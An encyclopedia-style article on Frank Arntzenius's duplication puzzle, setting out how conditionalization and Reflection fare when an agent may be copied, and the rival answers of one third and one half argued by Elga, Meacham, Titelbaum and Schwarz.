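# Arntzenius's Duplication Case: Rational Belief After an Agent Is Copied

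## The case and the two rules it challenges

Arntzenius's duplication case is a puzzle in the theory of rational belief. An agent on Earth knows that a fair coin will soon be tossed and that, only if it lands tails, a copy of them will come into existence on a planet called Twin Earth. The copy would have all the agent's memories and be in surroundings that look exactly the same. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent will notice nothing unusual. Before the toss, the agent should be as confident of heads as of tails. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius argued that after the toss the agent should be only one-third confident of heads, although nothing has happened that the agent did not fully expect.

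The case appeared in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2003. The paper presents five puzzles about rational people whose beliefs change in ways that violate the two standard rules named in its title.

### Credence and centred worlds

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 in rain is certain of it, and someone with credence 1/2 thinks it as likely as not. In the usual model, which Christopher Meacham describes in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, a person divides a total credence of 1 among all the possible worlds, meaning the complete ways things might be. A proposition is a set of worlds, and a person's credence in it is the sum of their credences in those worlds.

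This leaves out self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Meacham imagines two qualitatively identical sages, Zorn and Xingu, who live on qualitatively identical planets. Both know exactly which world they inhabit. If both believe that they are Zorn, Xingu is wrong but has no false belief about what the world is like.

The standard remedy is to replace possible worlds with centred worlds. It goes back to a suggestion by W. V. Quine, which David Lewis discussed in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). A centred world is a possible world together with a person and a time in it, so it fully specifies what the world is like and where in it one is. Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, calls it a "maximally specific predicament". Zorn's predicament and Xingu's are two centred worlds that share one ordinary world, and a sage who cannot tell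 which predicament is theirs divides credence between the two. Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little adjustment beyond replacing possible worlds with centred ones. That is about right for credences at a single moment, but difficulties arise when credences have to change.

### Conditionalization and Reflection

Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning from evidence. Let D_0 be the agent's credences now and D_t their credences at a later time t, and let X be everything the agent learns in between. Then for any Y,

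D_t(Y) = D_0(Y given X),

where D_0(Y given X) is D_0(Y and X) divided by D_0(X). In practice the agent strikes out the possibilities that X excludes and scales up the rest, in proportion, until they sum to 1 again. Suppose a dealer draws a card from a shuffled pack and is about to announce its colour. A player's credence that the card is a heart is 1/4. If the dealer announces red, the player strikes out the black suits and the credence rises to 1/2.

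Conditionalization has two consequences that matter for this case. First, learning something the agent was already certain of changes nothing, because it rules out nothing to which the agent gave any credence. Second, certainty is permanent, because if D_0(Y) = 1, then D_0(Y given X) is also 1 for any X to which the agent gave some credence.

Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, links present credences to anticipated ones:

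D_0(X given D_t(X) = p) = p.

Today's credence in rain should be 0.8 on the supposition that tomorrow's credence in rain will be 0.8. An agent normally does not know what tomorrow's credence will be, but the rule also implies that present credence must equal expected future credence. That is, D_0(X) must equal the sum of each possible value p of the later credence multiplied by the present credence that the later credence will be p. The card player satisfies this requirement. The player has credence 1/2 in hearing "red" and moving to 1/2, and credence 1/2 in hearing "black" and moving to 0, so the expected future credence is 1/4, which is the player's present credence.

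Van Fraassen (1995) explains this agreement in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*. The possible courses of evidence between now and t are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so one's current credence is a weighted average of the credences one would reach by conditionalizing on each of them. Anyone who conditionalizes therefore satisfies Reflection, but someone can satisfy Reflection without conditionalizing. Van Fraassen did not believe that rationality requires conditionalization, and he valued Reflection as a weaker requirement that might hold without it.

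In the same paper he generalized the rule to cover people whose credences are vague, and derived the 1984 version from it for people who have precise credences and know what they are. General Reflection, as he called it, requires one's present opinion to lie within the range spanned by the opinions one thinks one may come to have. He gave the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news. Under the forecaster's own manual, the morning figure is certain to be below 20 per cent, whatever data come in overnight. One can see that these procedures are flawed without offering the forecaster any bets. Van Fraassen did exclude some foreseen states of mind. For example, he did not count what a person will repeat under hypnosis as that person's opinion. A persuasive counterexample to Reflection therefore needs a later believer whose mind is working properly.

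### Five scenarios

Arntzenius builds up to the duplication case through five scenarios involving three Hindu gods. Vishnu supplies information, Brahma creates people and Shiva destroys them.

In scenario 1, Vishnu tells the agent that Brahma has just created two people in indistinguishable circumstances, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, and that the agent is one of them. If a fair coin lands heads, Shiva will destroy the person on Twin Earth. If it lands tails, Shiva will leave both alone. The agent has no evidence about how the coin will land or which planet they are on, and so gives credence 1/4 to each of four possibilities: Earth with heads, Earth with tails, Twin Earth with heads, and Twin Earth with tails. The even split between planets is an instance of an indifference principle that Elga defends, on which subjectively indistinguishable situations within one possible world deserve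 equal credence.

A person whom Shiva is going to destroy will find a letter. The agent finds none, which rules out Twin Earth with heads. The three remaining possibilities each had credence 1/4, and dividing by their total of 3/4 raises each to 1/3. The coin lands heads in only one of them, so the agent's credence in heads is now 1/3.

So far this is a textbook update. Before looking for the letter, the agent had credence 1/4 that it would be there, which would have made heads certain, and credence 3/4 that it would not, which would bring heads down to 1/3. The expected later credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, exactly where the agent began. (The printed text contains a slip at this point. Its list of remaining possibilities has Twin Earth with heads where the set-up leaves Earth with heads. Either way one heads possibility survives out of three, so the result stands.)

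Scenario 2 differs only in when the destruction happens. If the coin landed heads, Shiva has already destroyed the person on Twin Earth by the time Vishnu speaks. The agent no longer needs a letter, because being alive to hear the story provides the same evidence, and the agent's credence in heads is again 1/3. Carrying the answer over from Scenario 1 relies on order-independence, the assumption that the order in which the same evidence arrives doesn't affect the final credence.

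In scenario 3, the person on Earth has existed all along, and Brahma made only the one on Twin Earth, as a copy. The agent still can't settle the matter by remembering a life on Earth, because the copy would have the same memories. Elga makes this point about Dr. Evil, a villain who learns that philosophers have made a perfect duplicate of him. Both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and each knows that the other does, so neither can use the memory to tell which one he is. The original and the copy in the gods' version are in the same position, and the three possibilities keep their equal shares.

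In scenario 4, Arntzenius removes the short-lived twin, so Brahma makes no copy if the coin lands heads. This change seems irrelevant to the survivor, who in the previous scenario had no contact with the twin and learned nothing from the twin's brief existence. The agent could be on Earth after heads, on Earth after tails, or on Twin Earth after tails, and credence in heads is again 1/3.

None of these four agents breaks a rule. In the first scenario, the agent conditionalizes on a missing letter. In the next three, Vishnu tells the whole story after the coin has landed, and the agent had no earlier credence about that coin that could conflict with 1/3.

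Scenario 5 supplies the earlier credence. The agent is on Earth and knows it, and the toss has not yet happened. Vishnu explains in advance that on tails Brahma will create a copy on Twin Earth and on heads will not. The agent waits. Once the time of the toss has passed, the agent is in the same evidential position as the agent of scenario 4, and so should have the same credences. (The printed text refers here to scenario 5 itself, where it must mean scenario 4. This too leaves the result alone.)

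| Possibility | Credence before the toss | Credence after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| On Earth, tails | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| On Twin Earth, tails | 0 | 1/3 |

Conditionalization cannot produce this change. The agent was certain of being on Earth, and that credence has dropped to 2/3, but conditionalization never lowers a certainty. The agent also hasn't learned anything that bears on the coin, because the agent knew beforehand that the time of the toss would pass and that everything would look the same afterwards. Conditionalizing on what the agent fully expected leaves credence in heads at 1/2.

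Reflection fails just as clearly. Before the toss, the agent can work out that their later credence in heads will be 1/3 however the coin lands. On tails there will be two people with the agent's memories, but both will have credence 1/3, so the prediction does not depend on which of them counts as the agent. Expected future credence is therefore 1/3, while present credence is 1/2. General Reflection also fails, because 1/3 is the only credence the agent anticipates, and 1/2 lies outside that range. Although no hypnotist is involved, the agent resembles the forecaster who says 50 per cent in the evening and knows that the morning figure will be lower whatever happens overnight.

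In a footnote, Arntzenius likens scenario 5 to the duplicate case in Elga's paper. In Elga's case, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, then copy a sleeping man called Al whichever way it lands. Al wakes up unsure whether he is Al or the duplicate, but his credence in heads stays at 10 per cent because there are two people he could be after either result. In scenario 5, there is one person the agent could be after heads and two after tails. If the agent treats all three possibilities alike, the extra one raises the agent's credence in tails.

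### Shifting and spreading

Arntzenius traces the violations to two ways in which rational credences can develop that earlier theorists had overlooked. He calls them shifting and spreading.

Everyone's credences shift as time passes. Meacham, who credits the point to Arntzenius and Christopher Hitchcock, describes someone watching a clock they know to be accurate. At 6 pm the watcher is certain that it is 6 pm and gives no credence to its being 6:01. A minute later the two credences have swapped. Conditionalization cannot produce this change because it cannot raise a credence of 0. The watcher's credence has instead shifted from one centred world to a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) attributes the failure to the rule's purpose, which was to home in on hypotheses that stay true or stay false, such as those about the atomic number of lead.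 It reports a general consensus that the rule needs some amendment or supplement to handle beliefs about things that change, such as the time of day.

Reflection has similar trouble with beliefs whose truth changes over time. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *When centering matters* gives the example of someone who sees dark clouds and knows that it will soon rain. They expect to believe, correctly, that it is raining, but they should not believe it yet. This violates Reflection if the rule is read literally. The violation is no cause for alarm, because the watcher and the person under the clouds are only keeping track of their place in the world, without changing their minds about what it is like. If beliefs in scenario 5 changed only in this way, we could restrict both rules to beliefs about what the world is like and lose little.

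Spreading is more disruptive. It occurs when different histories lead to the same experience, so that a person who was sure which history was theirs can no longer tell. The clearest example is another of the paper's puzzles, in which a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). The guardians replace any memory of the sea route with a false memory of the mountains. As Meacham summarises it, a traveller on the mountain path is certain of heads, but on arrival should have credence 1/2 in heads, despite having forgotten nothing. The paper has three other puzzles. In one, a prisoner without a clock must judge the outcome of a coin toss from a light that is still on. In a variant by John Collins, the prisoner has two clocks that disagree. The third is about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot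 remember an earlier waking.

In Shangri La, the traveller who came by the mountains loses certainty because of a merely possible history, the one that would have happened on tails. Duplication can cause the same loss when both histories are actual. In Arntzenius's version without a coin, the agent knows that at midnight a copy of them will come into existence on Mars, in surroundings that look just like the agent's own. Before midnight, the agent is certain of being on Earth. After midnight, two people have the same memories and the same view, and the agent's credence is split equally between Earth and Mars.

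The agent's credence in being on Earth falls predictably from 1 to 1/2, which looks like a breach of Reflection. A defender of Reflection can reasonably reply that the agent has lost track of where they are without changing any opinion about the world. "I am on Earth" is a self-locating belief, so its truth depends on who holds it and when. Reflection compares two credences in the same claim, and it is not obvious what that claim would be here. If it is that the original stays on Earth while the copy is on Mars, the agent is certain of it both before and after midnight. If it is that the agent will be on Earth after midnight, its meaning depends on which of the later people the agent will be, which is a question about personal identity as much as about belief.

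The coin rules out this reply, because whether it landed heads has the same answer for the original and the copy, both before and after midnight. When credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the agent has changed their opinion about the world, foreseeably and without any surprising evidence. Uncertainty about location has affected a belief that is not about location. The rival updating rules that keep credence in heads at 1/2 are attempts to prevent this.

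In the main text, Arntzenius writes as though a rational agent's credence should spread over the indistinguishable possibilities, but in footnote 10 he retreats to the weaker claim that spreading it is at least permissible. The weaker claim is enough for his attack on the two rules. Conditionalization and Reflection are supposed to be requirements, so that anyone who departs from them is to that extent irrational, and a single permissible departure refutes a requirement. Showing that an agent who stays at 1/2 is also reasonable would therefore not save the rules. To defend them in their original form, one has to show either that the agent who moves to 1/3 has made a mistake, or that the rules were never meant for an agent who may not be rationally bound by the earlier beliefs they wake up with.

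## The view that credence in heads should fall to one third

The simplest argument for 1/3 works backwards from the credence the agent should have after learning where they are. Suppose that some time after the toss, Vishnu tells everyone who has the agent's memories which planet they are on, and the agent hears that they are on Earth. If the agent should then have credence 1/2 in heads, their credence must have been lower just before they heard the news.

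### Learning that one is on Earth

The argument that the agent should end with credence 1/2 in heads assumes that the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference. A second agent might be in the same situation, except that Vishnu makes the announcement at the instant of the toss, so this agent never doubts that they are on Earth. The second agent has learned nothing about the coin and should stay at 1/2. Once Vishnu has told the first agent too, both have the same evidence and differ only in when they got it, so the first agent should also end at 1/2.

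Let a be the first agent's credence, just before the news, in being on Earth after heads, b their credence in being on Earth after tails, and c their credence in being on Twin Earth after tails. These sum to 1. The news rules out Twin Earth, so the agent's new credence in heads is a/(a + b). This equals 1/2 only if a = b, in which case their credence in heads before the news was (1 − c)/2. That is 1/3 if they thought the three possibilities equally likely, and 2/5 if they gave 1/5 to being the copy. Their credence is 1/2 both before and after the news only if they were certain of not being the copy (c = 0).

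An opponent must therefore deny either that the agent should end at 1/2 or that the agent should conditionalize on the news. In the Sleeping Beauty case, Lewis denied the first claim. Beauty wakes once after heads, on Monday, and twice after tails, on Monday and Tuesday. Lewis held that she should keep credence 1/2 in heads when she wakes and move to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. If copying is treated the same way, the agent would begin with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails possibilities, and learning that they are on Earth would raise their credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

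Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, argued against Lewis by comparing Beauty on Sunday night with Beauty on Monday night, after the experimenters have told her the day. At both times she knows what day it is, so she can replace "today" with the day's name in everything she believes. Her beliefs are then all about the world, and nothing she has learned in between bears on them, so her credence in heads should be the same at both times. An agent who knows they are on Earth both before the toss and after Vishnu's announcement can replace "I" with "the person on Earth" in the same way.

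Lewis's position also conflicts with the most natural motive for staying at 1/2, the idea that purely self-locating news should never change one's opinion about what the world is like. Titelbaum calls this the Relevance-Limiting Thesis and points out that Lewis violates it, since learning that it is Monday raises Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Anyone who keeps the thesis has to hold credence in heads at 1/2 throughout, and so must deny that the agent should simply conditionalize on the news. Nick Bostrom took this position about Beauty. On his view, she learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so today, and there is no reason why the two together should favour heads. Titelbaum replied that Beauty knew all along that she would be told the day, so the extra information only reflects the passing of time.

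Schwarz's 2003 blog post *The Farrington Cases* contains two objections that concern copying directly. Farrington does not know whether it is after 4:30 or how a fair coin landed. He then learns that researchers make a duplicate of him at 4:30 if and only if the coin landed tails. This leaves five possibilities. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that each should get credence 1/5, because if Farrington then learns that he is the original, he should give the remaining four equal credence. Schwarz compared this with someone who hears that they will very probably turn into a frog at 4:30 and then notices that they are not a frog. That person should become much more confident that it is still before 4:30, and learning that one is the original should likewise favour the hypotheses on which there is no copy. But the defender of 1/3 agrees, since on that view learning that one is on Earth raises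 credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2. The frog example counts against 1/3 only if the prospect of copying had not already lowered credence in heads, which is the point in dispute.

The second objection is better. Cian Dorr had defended the same five equal shares by starting with a case in which the researchers make a duplicate however the coin lands. That gives eight equal possibilities, and an authority then rules out three of them. Arntzenius's scenarios similarly move from a twin who exists either way to a copy who exists only if the coin lands tails. Schwarz replied that ruling out a possibility can affect credences differently from its never having been open. Suppose someone tosses two coins and announces that the result was not heads followed by tails. The three remaining results deserve credence 1/3 each. Now suppose the second coin starts heads up and is tossed only if the first lands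 tails. The same three results are possible, but the credence that the first coin landed heads should be 1/2.

So a list of open possibilities does not settle how likely they are, and Arntzenius's step of removing the short-lived twin needs more justification than it seems to. But copying may not resemble the second of these set-ups. There, a further toss divides the tails possibilities in two, and its outcome is evidence about the first coin. With copying, no toss decides which of two people the agent will turn out to be. If the coin lands tails, it is certain that there is someone with the agent's memories on Earth and someone with those memories on Twin Earth.

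### Equal shares for Earth and Twin Earth

Elga's argument about Sleeping Beauty reaches 1/3 in a different way. When the argument is applied to copying, the indifference principle makes b equal to c, because after tails the agent cannot tell the two locations apart. A separate argument makes a equal to b, so each of the three shares is 1/3.

For Beauty, Elga supported the second equality by delaying the toss. The experimenters wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they may as well toss the coin on Monday night. Once she knows it is Monday, she knows the fair coin hasn't been tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. This argument doesn't carry over directly to Arntzenius's case. There, the copy comes into existence as soon as the coin lands tails, so the toss is over before the agent has any reason to wonder where they are.

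Meacham reconstructs the argument with a Continuity Principle in place of the delayed toss. The person on Earth after heads is the person who was waiting for the toss, a moment later, and so is the person on Earth after tails. Since the agent gave heads and tails equal credence while waiting, these two later possibilities should also get equal credence. In the tails world, being the copy gets the same credence as being the original, so heads gets 1/3. Meacham notes that the argument works whatever the agent's reason for starting at 1/2, whether the fairness of the coin or something else. An earlier draft of Meacham's paper assumes that duplication should get the same treatment as Sleeping Beauty. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, attributes the answer 1/3 to Elga for fission as well.

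Giving up the indifference principle would not bring credence in heads back to 1/2. If the agent thinks that after tails they are twice as likely to be on Earth as on Twin Earth, their credences in heads on Earth, tails on Earth, and tails on Twin Earth are in the ratio 2:2:1, so heads gets 2/5. To keep 1/2, an opponent must reject the equality between heads on Earth and tails on Earth. Lewis accepted the indifference principle, so on Meacham's reading he must have rejected continuity for any world in which the number of candidates grows. Meacham keeps credence in each world fixed unless evidence rules some world out, then divides each world's credence among the candidates there.

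### A description in place of "I"

Titelbaum gives another argument, which uses neither indifference nor the delayed toss. He thinks Beauty's waking is a problem because she has no description that she can be sure picks out the day she calls "today". To supply one, he adds a friend who rolls a die and, depending on the result, shows her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. When she wakes and sees red, she can replace "today" with "the red paper day". All her relevant beliefs are now about the world, so ordinary conditionalization applies to them. She has learned that she is awake on the red paper day. This was certain to happen if the coin landed tails but had a chance of only 1/2 if it landed heads, so her credence in heads falls.

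Titelbaum works this out for Sleeping Beauty. He remarks that a version in which the experimenters make a perfect copy of Beauty would be "structurally identical", with "I" as the troublesome word instead of "today". Applying the coloured papers to copying extends his argument, but his remark gives a reason to do so. Suppose there is one red room and one blue room. If the coin lands heads, a second fair coin determines which room the agent wakes in. If the first coin lands tails, the original and the copy wake in different rooms.

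| Possibility | Credence before the toss | Someone wakes in the red room | Someone wakes in the blue room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, second coin picks red | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| Heads, second coin picks blue | 1/4 | No | Yes |
| Tails | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |

When the agent wakes and sees red, "the person in the red room" fits exactly one candidate, so the agent can use it in place of "I". Their evidence about the world is that someone has woken in the red room, which rules out the middle row. Credence in heads becomes (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. The colours have nothing to do with the toss, so if 1/3 is right here, it should also be right in the case without colours.

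Seeing blue also gives a credence of 1/3 in heads. Meacham raised this objection using a black room and a white room, but against Meacham's own earlier rule rather than Titelbaum. That rule leaves credence in heads at 1/2 until the agent opens their eyes, then lowers it to 1/3 whichever colour they see. Meacham found it hard to see how evidence could justify a change that every possible piece of evidence would produce, and proposed a Learning Principle to forbid such changes.

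Titelbaum says that the calculation for blue would be identical. His argument depends on this, because if red and blue gave different answers, adding the papers to the story would not be harmless. He also believes that Beauty's credence should fall when she wakes without any papers, so he already accepts a fall that she can foresee. That makes his view consistent, but it doesn't explain how the fall could be reasonable.

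The table shows why the fall is predictable. Before the toss, the agent has credence 3/4 that someone will wake in the red room and 3/4 that someone will wake in the blue room. These add up to more than 1 because on tails both happen. Van Fraassen expected present credence to be an average of future credences because the possible courses of evidence exclude one another, which they don't do in this case.

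An outsider who telephones the red room and gets an answer should also move to 1/3, by the same calculation. But the outsider, like the agent who looked for Shiva's letter, could have got the opposite result, in this case no answer, and become certain of heads, so their expected later credence is still 1/2. The copied agent could never have found their own room empty. An opponent can therefore accept the outsider's calculation but deny that it applies to the agent, whose evidence is "I see red" and not merely "someone does". The opponent will say that only one of the agent's two successors sees red on tails, so seeing red is no more likely on tails than on heads, and the credence should stay at 1/2. Titelbaum's method rules out this reply by treating "I" as just another name for the person in the red room, which is the premise the opponent should deny.

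### The Many Brains objection

An agent who moves to 1/3 lets the number of copies in a world raise their credence in that world. Meacham's Many Brains objection applies this step repeatedly. Most people would give a very small but nonzero credence to the hypothesis that someone is constantly making brains in vats whose experiences are indistinguishable from their own. The continuity assumption fixes the ratio between an agent's credence in being the original in the copying world and their credence in being in the ordinary world. Indifference requires them to have as much credence in being each new brain as in being the original. Their credence in the copying hypothesis therefore rises with every brain, merely because time has passed.

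If the hypothesis starts at credence p with one candidate, its credence once there are N candidates is

pN / (pN + 1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and 99 copies, N is 100 and the result is 1/1.99, or about 0.50. With N = 10,000, it is about 0.99. As N grows without limit, the credence approaches 1, and so does the person's credence that they are a brain in a vat. The same formula applies to Arntzenius's case, where p = 1/2 and N = 2, so credence in tails is 2/3.

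The draft credits the underlying argument to the philosopher Tim Maudlin. The published paper thanks Maudlin for comments on Elga's view and on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Meacham considers the result worse than most sceptical puzzles because it requires no outlandish starting point. It applies to people like us as long as we give the hypothesis some credence, and it works equally well with duplicates on distant planets.

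Meacham may overstate the speed of the change when he warns that we will come to believe in the brains "in a little while". The speed depends on the proportional increase in the number of candidates. If the copying has gone on at a steady rate for a thousand years and our credence in it is now 0.01, that credence will take about another 98,000 years to reach 1/2. It will still rise, however, and Schwarz's version of the worry does not involve waiting. Farrington's watch and all the clocks around him show that it is shortly after noon, so he gives a credence of only 0.001 to its being after 4:30. He now hears that on tails the researchers will make a million duplicates at 4:30. If every candidate gets equal weight, he should be more than 99 per cent confident that the clocks are wrong, which Schwarz thought very odd.

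In his draft, Meacham considers several ways a defender of 1/3 could avoid the problem. One is to give zero credence to worlds that contain copies of oneself, so that the hypothesis has no credence to multiply. But then a scientist who had just switched on a working duplication machine would have to be certain that it will fail, with no reason to expect a fault. Giving such worlds infinitesimal credence would be no better. The proposal clearly fails in Arntzenius's case, because tails guarantees a copy, so an agent who ruled out copies would have to be certain of heads before the coin was tossed.

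Another way to stop the runaway growth is to give each new copy less weight than the one before. Suppose the first gets half the original's share, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. However many copies there are, their shares together never exceed the original's, and a hypothesis that starts at 0.01 never rises above 0.02. But this weighting gives up the indifference principle, and heads would again get 2/5 in Arntzenius's case instead of 1/3. The agent's credence would still fall predictably, so the conflict with Conditionalization and Reflection would remain. It is also hard to see what could justify the weights, since someone who may be any of fifty indistinguishable copies has no evidence that they are more likely to be the first than the fiftieth. Meacham is not very attached to indifference principles, but he thinks that people often do, quite reasonably, spread their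 credence evenly over such possibilities, and that doing so should not commit them to believing in the vats.

Meacham concludes that the two remaining premises cause the problem: that credences in being the original in different worlds keep their old ratios when copies appear, and that credence should be assigned directly to centred worlds rather than first being divided among possible worlds. Someone who rejects either premise need not become more confident that the copies exist as their number increases, and can keep credence in heads at 1/2 when the agent is copied.

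## The view that credence in heads should stay at one half

Under Meacham's 2008 rule, an agent's credence in a possible world changes only when evidence rules out some world or, as in Shangri La, makes a ruled-out world possible again. Copying does neither, because the agent always knew there would be one candidate for who they are after heads and two after tails. Their credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2.

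### Keeping worlds apart

The rule starts from hypothetical priors, a fixed set of numbers representing how the agent is disposed to respond to evidence. The agent rules out every world in which nobody could have their present evidence, and scales up the priors of the rest to sum to 1. They then divide each world's credence among its centred worlds. Meacham compares credence to water in a tank with a separate compartment for each world. Adding a centred world spreads the water in its compartment more thinly, but water moves between compartments only when a whole compartment disappears. Meacham acknowledges that Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle published essentially the same rule in 1993.

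In Arntzenius's case, the agent assigns credence 1/2 each to heads and tails. After the toss, an agent who is indifferent between the two planets splits the tails half into 1/4 for Earth and 1/4 for Twin Earth. If Vishnu then announces that they are on Earth, they rule out Twin Earth and assign the whole tails half to being on Earth. Their credence in heads is 1/2 before the toss, after it, and after the announcement. The rule therefore agrees with the argument from order-independence about what the agent's final credence should be.

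Before the announcement, the agent thinks it twice as likely that the coin landed heads and they are on Earth as that it landed tails and they are on Earth. Afterwards, they think the two equally likely, even though the announcement fits both equally well. This change is odd because ordinary conditionalization never alters the ratio between possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Meacham accepts it because the announcement rules out no world and so, on this view, gives the agent no reason to change their mind about the coin.

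To support that view, Meacham imagines scientists who toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they create a batch of brains in vats every day at noon, each subjectively identical to the agent, and destroy half of the new batch at midnight. If it lands heads, they do nothing. Elga's reasoning leaves the agent almost certain of tails in the end, as in the Many Brains objection. Lewis's reasoning leaves the agent almost certain of heads, because creating new brains doesn't change the agent's credence but each midnight lowers the credence in tails. Meacham thinks the agent's credence should stay at 1/2 throughout.

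The drop at midnight is easier to defend than Meacham's example suggests. If the coin landed tails, the agent might have been one of the brains due for destruction. Surviving until a minute later is therefore some evidence for heads, just as the missing letter was evidence against the result that would have led Shiva to destroy someone.

More seriously, the 2008 rule can make an agent's credence move predictably in response to what they see after copying, as it did in the coloured rooms. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, shows that this problem also affects a serious hypothesis in physics. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. Suppose an observer gives this interpretation credence 1/2 and is about to make a measurement with two equally likely outcomes, M and T. If they see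 M, they rule out the ordinary worlds in which the outcome is T. They rule out no Everett worlds, because each contains someone who sees M. Their credence in the Everett interpretation therefore rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and seeing T would have had the same effect. The odds in favour of the interpretation double with every such measurement, so after ten they are 1,024 to 1, whatever the results.

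Meacham had considered a similar case, in which scientists create brains in vats to match every experience the agent might have next. He replied that it would mislead only people with very unusual beliefs. That reply is less convincing for a hypothesis that physicists defend. Schwarz proposes letting observers conditionalize on "I am looking at M" as well as on the fact that someone is looking at M. This requires a rule for updating self-locating beliefs directly.

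### Moving credence to successors

Meacham proposed such a rule in 2010. It relates an agent's credences to the ones they held a moment earlier:

cr_e(a) = cr(ep(a) given ep(e)).

Here cr is the earlier credence function and cr_e is the later one, after the agent has learned e. ep(a) means that one is the predecessor of a situation in which a holds, or roughly that a is about to be true of oneself. At 6 pm the clock-watcher is certain of being the predecessor of someone for whom it is 6:01, so a minute later they are certain that it is 6:01. If they look away and think there is an even chance that their next evidence will arrive at 6:01, they will have credence 1/2 that it is 6:01 when it arrives. The rule can also handle cases in which the agent may die. If a coin toss will kill the agent on tails, only the heads possibilities have successors, so an agent who finds themselves alive becomes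 certain of heads.

Fission breaks the rule. Suppose the agent knows that they are in centred world c and are about to split into two people, F1 and F2, who will have the same evidence. Since c is the predecessor of both, the agent's later credence in being F1 is

cr(ep(F1) given ep(F1 or F2)) = cr(c given c) = 1.

The same calculation gives credence 1 to being F2, and an agent can't coherently be certain of being two different people. If the agent splits only on tails, the rule assigns 1/2 to the single successor after heads and 1/2 to each of the two successors after tails, so the credences add up to 3/2.

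Meacham considers two repairs. The global repair divides the credence in every possibility by 3/2. Each successor then gets 1/3, as in Arntzenius's answer, and a successor who learns that they are in the place that is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails returns to credence 1/2 in heads. The local repair scales credences within each world, so each world keeps its earlier credence. Credence in heads stays at 1/2, the two successors after tails get 1/4 each, and the same news about location raises credence in heads to 2/3, as on Lewis's view. Unlike the 2008 rule, the local rule does not restore the credence that tails loses when the news rules out one of its two successors.

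Meacham introduces the Learning Principle to choose between the repairs. Under this principle, an agent's present credences about the world must lie within the range of credences that an updating rule prescribes to the agent's possible successors. A rule is defective if, for example, every possible successor will have a lower credence in heads than the agent has now. Beliefs about the time are exempt because they should change predictably. The principle must also include stand-ins for successors who would have existed if the agent had not died. Otherwise, it would rule out becoming certain of heads after surviving the deadly coin toss.

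The global repair fails this test because it moves every successor's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, whatever they learn. The 2008 rule fails it in the coloured rooms. Meacham proves that the local rule passes in general by showing that present credence in any claim about the world is a weighted average of the credences the rule prescribes. The local rule also passes when someone destroys some of the candidates, because an agent who might be destroyed has a stand-in who is certain of tails, which balances the survivors' increased confidence in heads.

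The principle should not trouble anyone Arntzenius has already persuaded. Meacham arrived at it by asking what was strange about answers such as 1/3, so it largely restates the intuition that they are strange as a general requirement. Meacham also gives a separate reason for treating beliefs about the world differently from beliefs about time. An agent's successor may live at a different time or be a different individual, but must be in the same world, so the exemption for beliefs about time is not arbitrary. Arntzenius can still agree that the result of the toss stays fixed while denying that a rational opinion about it must stay fixed.

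### Shifted conditioning

Schwarz objects that even the local rule allows a predictable change of the kind Meacham wanted to prevent. Suppose an agent knows which world they are in, but not whether they are on planet X, Y or Z, and gives each planet credence 1/3. The person on Y is about to learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X will split into two successors, one of whom will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday.

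The local rule gives each of the four successors 1/4, because all four are in the same world and their unscaled credences are equal. Credence in being on X has therefore risen to 1/2. It stays at 1/2 when the agent learns which day it is, because one successor on X and one on another planet remain. Meacham's Learning Principle allows this, because "I am on planet X" is a self-locating belief. But nobody in the story changes planet, so the belief's truth-value is as stable as that of any belief about a coin. Schwarz applies the requirement to every claim that is certain not to change its truth-value, including this one.

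Schwarz's shifted conditioning avoids the increase by dividing a centred world's credence among its successors before any scaling takes place. For each centred world v and each successor w, a transition probability τ_v(w) gives the share of v's credence that the agent should move to w. The shares from any one v sum to 1. If P is the earlier credence function, the shifted credence in w is

P*(w) = the sum, over all v, of P(v) × τ_v(w).

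The agent then conditionalizes P* on the new evidence. Schwarz's slogan is "you can't bequeath more than you own". If the two successors from X split the 1/3 credence in X equally, they get 1/6 each, while those on Y and Z get 1/3 each. If the agent learns that it is Monday, their credence in being on X is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, as it was at the start.

Schwarz illustrates the coin case with Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Overnight, a machine scans and destroys Fred's body and rebuilds him on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it also rebuilds him on Tuesday. Fred starts with 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. Shifting moves all the heads credence to the Monday successor and splits the tails credence equally:

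| Possibility | Credence after shifting | Credence after learning "I am on Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, on Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tails, on Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, on Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 |

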